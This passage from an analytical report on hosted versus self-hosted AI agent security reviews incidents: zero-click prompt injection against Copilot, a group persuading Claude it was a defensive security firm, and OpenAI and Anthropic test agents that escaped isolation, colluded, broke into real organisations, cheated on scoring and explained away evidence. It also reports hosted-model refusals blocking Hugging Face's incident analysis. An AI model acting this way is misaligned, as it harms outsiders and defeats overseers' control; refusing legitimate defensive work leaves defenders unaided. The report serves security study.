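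*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described the three newest flaws on 3 December. As with EchoLeak, an unread email was enough to make Copilot leak data, which could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had documented that Copilot's code workspace blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which dates the fixes to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

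The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) attributes EchoLeak's discovery to the same team. Their employer, Cato Networks, sells protection for AI systems, but the record supports their conclusion. Microsoft has fixed six such flaws in Copilot, and each fix seems to have blocked one way to get data out while leaving Copilot with access to private data and emails from strangers.

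The researchers knew of no real attacks using ReLeak. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because customers are unlikely to notice an attack that comes from the host's machines, and researchers depend on the host to search its records.

Lists of AI incidents can also make these flaws look worse than they were. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry, describes SearchLeak as directly causing harm. The Next Web reports only that the flaw could have let an attacker steal data. Counting such entries as breaches would overstate the harm from hosted assistants, though the count would also leave out any theft that nobody had noticed.

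A flaw in a hosted service can also let one user attack another. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that a malicious shared conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of any signed-in user who opened it, and read their private chats. People often trust a link to chatgpt.com more than one to an unknown site, which would have helped an attacker. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

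A hosting company can itself be a source of prompt injection. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts requesting local data and the agents' operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company says it will stop.

### Thefts inside the model hosts

An agent's messages usually go to a hosted model, so an intruder at the model's host can read them regardless of where the agent runs. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such hosts, dropped three of them in November 2026 after the security company Dragos found that attackers had been copying customers' requests inside all three. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the three hosts knew until Dragos told them (The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026)).

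Dragos found the thefts by sending about two million requests containing unique web links and credentials between July and November, then watching for anyone using them. In the largest case, it sent a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in one request to one host, so when someone tried a key, Dragos knew which host had leaked it. The attacker stole every key sent during certain short periods in late October, including some in requests that the host rejected before any model ran. The attacker was therefore copying traffic as it arrived.

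Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too. In some cases the attackers tried the stolen AWS keys within hours and attempted to create new accounts to keep their access. If the clinic's agent had sent a password in one of these requests, they could have used it the same way.

Some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to keep the host from storing them. The setting can't stop an intruder who copies requests as they come in. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI company had opened the secret links in more than half of the bait requests sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. American hosts that resell those models triggered the same activity, so choosing a host in a particular country didn't guarantee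 where the text went.

In another leak, which involved no break-in, some sellers on a marketplace for AI models offered the lowest prices and recorded the contents of the requests they received. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two requests and tried them by hand.

Dragos's method detects only thieves who use the bait keys. It would have missed an intruder who copied patients' messages but left the keys alone, so the number of affected hosts could be higher. The thefts found so far also affected self-hosted agents that used these hosts. The clinic could have avoided them by running the model on its own machine, and might have avoided them by choosing a more careful host.

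### The open database at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and chat. It holds a token for each agent but doesn't run them, and many are self-hosted. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations included keys to OpenAI accounts, so the mistake also exposed accounts at an unrelated company.

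The cause was a missing setting. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service whose public keys are safe to publish only if the customer also restricts which records each visitor can see. Moltbook hadn't done so. Its founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. As with Zellis and MOVEit, who counts as the host depends on perspective, because Moltbook made the mistake as a customer of Supabase but was the host for its own users.

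The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so far fewer people were at risk than the number of tokens suggests. But anyone could also rewrite existing posts, which thousands of agents read, so an attacker could have planted instructions in a popular post and reached many privately run agents at once. Tenable, a security company whose researcher joined the site posing as a bot, warned that the leaked keys would let an attacker impersonate agents and inject prompts.

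Moltbook closed the last hole less than three hours after Wiz's report. Its first repair had protected the tokens and email addresses but left the posts open to changes, so Wiz had to report again. Central control made a quick repair possible, but it doesn't help identify who had already copied the data. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same mistake, so it can't have been hard to find.

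### Counting AI incidents

In IBM's 2025 figures, 29% of AI incidents involved vendors' AI delivered as a hosted service and 19% involved vendors' AI on customers' premises. These are shares of incidents rather than incident rates, so they can't show which is safer.

The numbers behind these percentages are also small. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports that 13% of the 600 organisations had a breach related to their AI, which is about 78. If each had one incident, 29% is about 23 organisations and 19% about 15. Even if equal numbers of organisations used each kind, and both kinds were equally risky, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

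Security Management's account of the 2026 edition gives no new split by hosting, but it has a more useful pair of figures. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on who could use their AI. Across all the organisations studied, 40% had some controls. Here we can estimate a relative rate, as in the earlier formula:

(92 / 60) ÷ (8 / 40) ≈ 7.7

Organisations without controls would then have been nearly eight times as likely to report an AI-related breach as those with them. That ratio is probably too high, because "proper" controls are a stricter standard than "some" controls. If only half of the organisations with controls had proper ones, the ratio would be about 2.9. The sample also includes only organisations that had a breach of some kind, and those without controls may have been careless in other ways. Still, customers on AWS's platform are responsible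 for controls of this kind.

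## Can a host keep agents and their users from harming outsiders?

Agents can also harm people who don't use them. An OpenClaw agent manipulated a gym's booking queue on its owner's behalf, and some people use agents to break into other organisations. If the owner runs both the agent and the model, nobody else can monitor what the agent does. A company that hosts the model receives every request, keeps logs and can cut off the user's access.

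### What a host can see across accounts

A host can see one user attacking many organisations, while each victim sees only the attack on itself. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Hosts also get tips from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

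Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group misusing Claude Code, its programming agent. The group, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, was trying to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

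Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Without the host's records, the victims might never have learned that the attacks were connected. But the group had avoided detection long enough to launch the campaign by persuading Claude that it was a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and banning accounts doesn't remove intruders who are already inside those networks.

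### How much happens before a ban

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian campaign had used seven fake journalists to place or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been running for about 15 months. The Russian campaign had used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of its false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

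The bans couldn't undo any of that. They may not have set the campaigns back much either, because OpenAI said the operations closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. But the host did learn things that the outlets' editors couldn't have known. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which revealed to OpenAI what they were trying to do.

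Thieves work much faster than propagandists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, they used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a group breaks into one organisation a day and the host bans it after ten days, ten organisations will have lost data. Only a safeguard that blocks requests as they arrive can protect the first victim.

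Criminals also used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such an attacker looks to a host at first like the customer who owns the key. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how quickly it catches a typical attacker.

### Where banned users go

A banned user can open another account, switch to another host or download a model and run it privately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. Resold access still passes through the host, which can look for it and cut it off, but the maker of an open model can't see what people do with their copies.

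OpenAI has described several users who came back or also used other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company banned a Russian operation it had written about a year earlier, and that the operation had also tried other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". Anthropic found that the methods it documented in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that anyone can download.

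The number of bans doesn't reveal how much harm they prevented. A simple estimate is

share of harm prevented = 1 − *m* × *r*

where *m* is the share of banned users who carry on with another model, and *r* is how much harm they do with it compared with before. Suppose a host bans 100 attackers who would each have broken into ten organisations. If 60 of them move to a model that makes them half as effective, they break into 300 organisations, and the bans have prevented 70% of the harm. If 90 move to a model that is just as good, the bans have prevented only 10%. The host would report 100 bans in both cases.

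Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can measure *m* or *r* from its own records, because neither can see what users do after it bans them. An outside researcher could estimate the product by counting a group's victims or articles before and after a ban. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match its own models' abilities soon, which would push *r* towards 1.

Many unrestricted models are already available. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a count by the security company ThreatDown of more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers describe them as free of guardrails. These models had 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads don't measure misuse, since one automated system can download the same model thousands of times and many users have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse.

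Misuse may also shift from one of a host's products to another. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found misuse only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not on the newer Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may have chosen the models that were easier to misuse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

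Bans and warnings address harm by customers, but a host's own agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had left out the safeguards that normally block requests for such attacks, to measure the models' full ability, and had relied on isolating the agents from the internet.

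METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Some agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

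The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and several of its credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also got into an application that a customer ran on Modal, another cloud service, and used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

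Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents first left messages for one another during training on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that supplied them with software. The security team repaired it, but the people leading the response didn't know how the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed.

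Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, while agents were breaking into one of its research clusters, and connected the two incidents the next day. Microsoft had also learned about the 2023 email theft from one of the victims, the State Department.

METR's account is the main outside check on OpenAI's, but it has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the work.

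Running so many agents on shared systems made the attack larger. The agents pooled discoveries that single agents couldn't have made, and many kept working on the attack after leaving their original tasks. A thousand clinics that each ran one agent would be less likely to create such a group by accident, though Moltbook gave thousands of privately run agents a place to exchange messages. But central control let OpenAI stop the tests once it understood the problem, lock away the model responsible and give investigators more than a thousand transcripts.

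### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The first search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident.

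Irregular, an outside company, built all of the tests. In each one, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew until July. Email and policy-file hosts also made most of their mismatches when two companies had to coordinate.

In the most serious of the first three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. If the model had published the program in a more popular form, far more systems might have run it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it recognised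 that the target was real.

The table compares how long the operators took to notice.

| Incident | Break-in | Operator noticed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | The victim |
| Anthropic's first three | From April 2026 | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth | January 2026 | August | Anthropic |

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. They found out because Anthropic had kept records and searched them, which the owner of a single self-hosted agent probably wouldn't do. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But it started searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the oldest break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

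Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A host can give every customer a better-behaved model, but 30% is still high for a test whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems.

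These tests ran without the normal safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer's hosted agent would attack a stranger. Anthropic found that safeguards from one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The incidents are still evidence against trusting expert operators to contain agents without outside checks. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently.

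### When the rules stop the defenders

Hugging Face had to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had touched. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

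The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed on Hugging Face's systems, which matters because Dragos found thefts inside three model hosts.

The refusals affected Hugging Face much as an outage at the model host would have, but it had a backup. They probably did little harm because the company had the staff and computers to run a large model. A clinic in the same position would have neither. Without another model or outside help, it could lose days while an intruder might still be using its passwords.

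Relaxing the rules for everyone would help attackers too. Suppose a host receives 1,000 requests containing real attack code, 900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. If it blocks them all, it turns away 900 defenders. If it can verify two thirds of the defenders in advance, it turns away only 300 and still blocks every attacker. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that verifies defenders in advance, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the incident.

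Verification has to happen before an emergency and rest on more than the user's word, since the espionage group also claimed to be doing defensive work. Hugging Face advises organisations to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, though it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It has an interest in that advice because it distributes open models, but its own investigation is good evidence for it. An attacker banned by a host could also still use the same kind of model.
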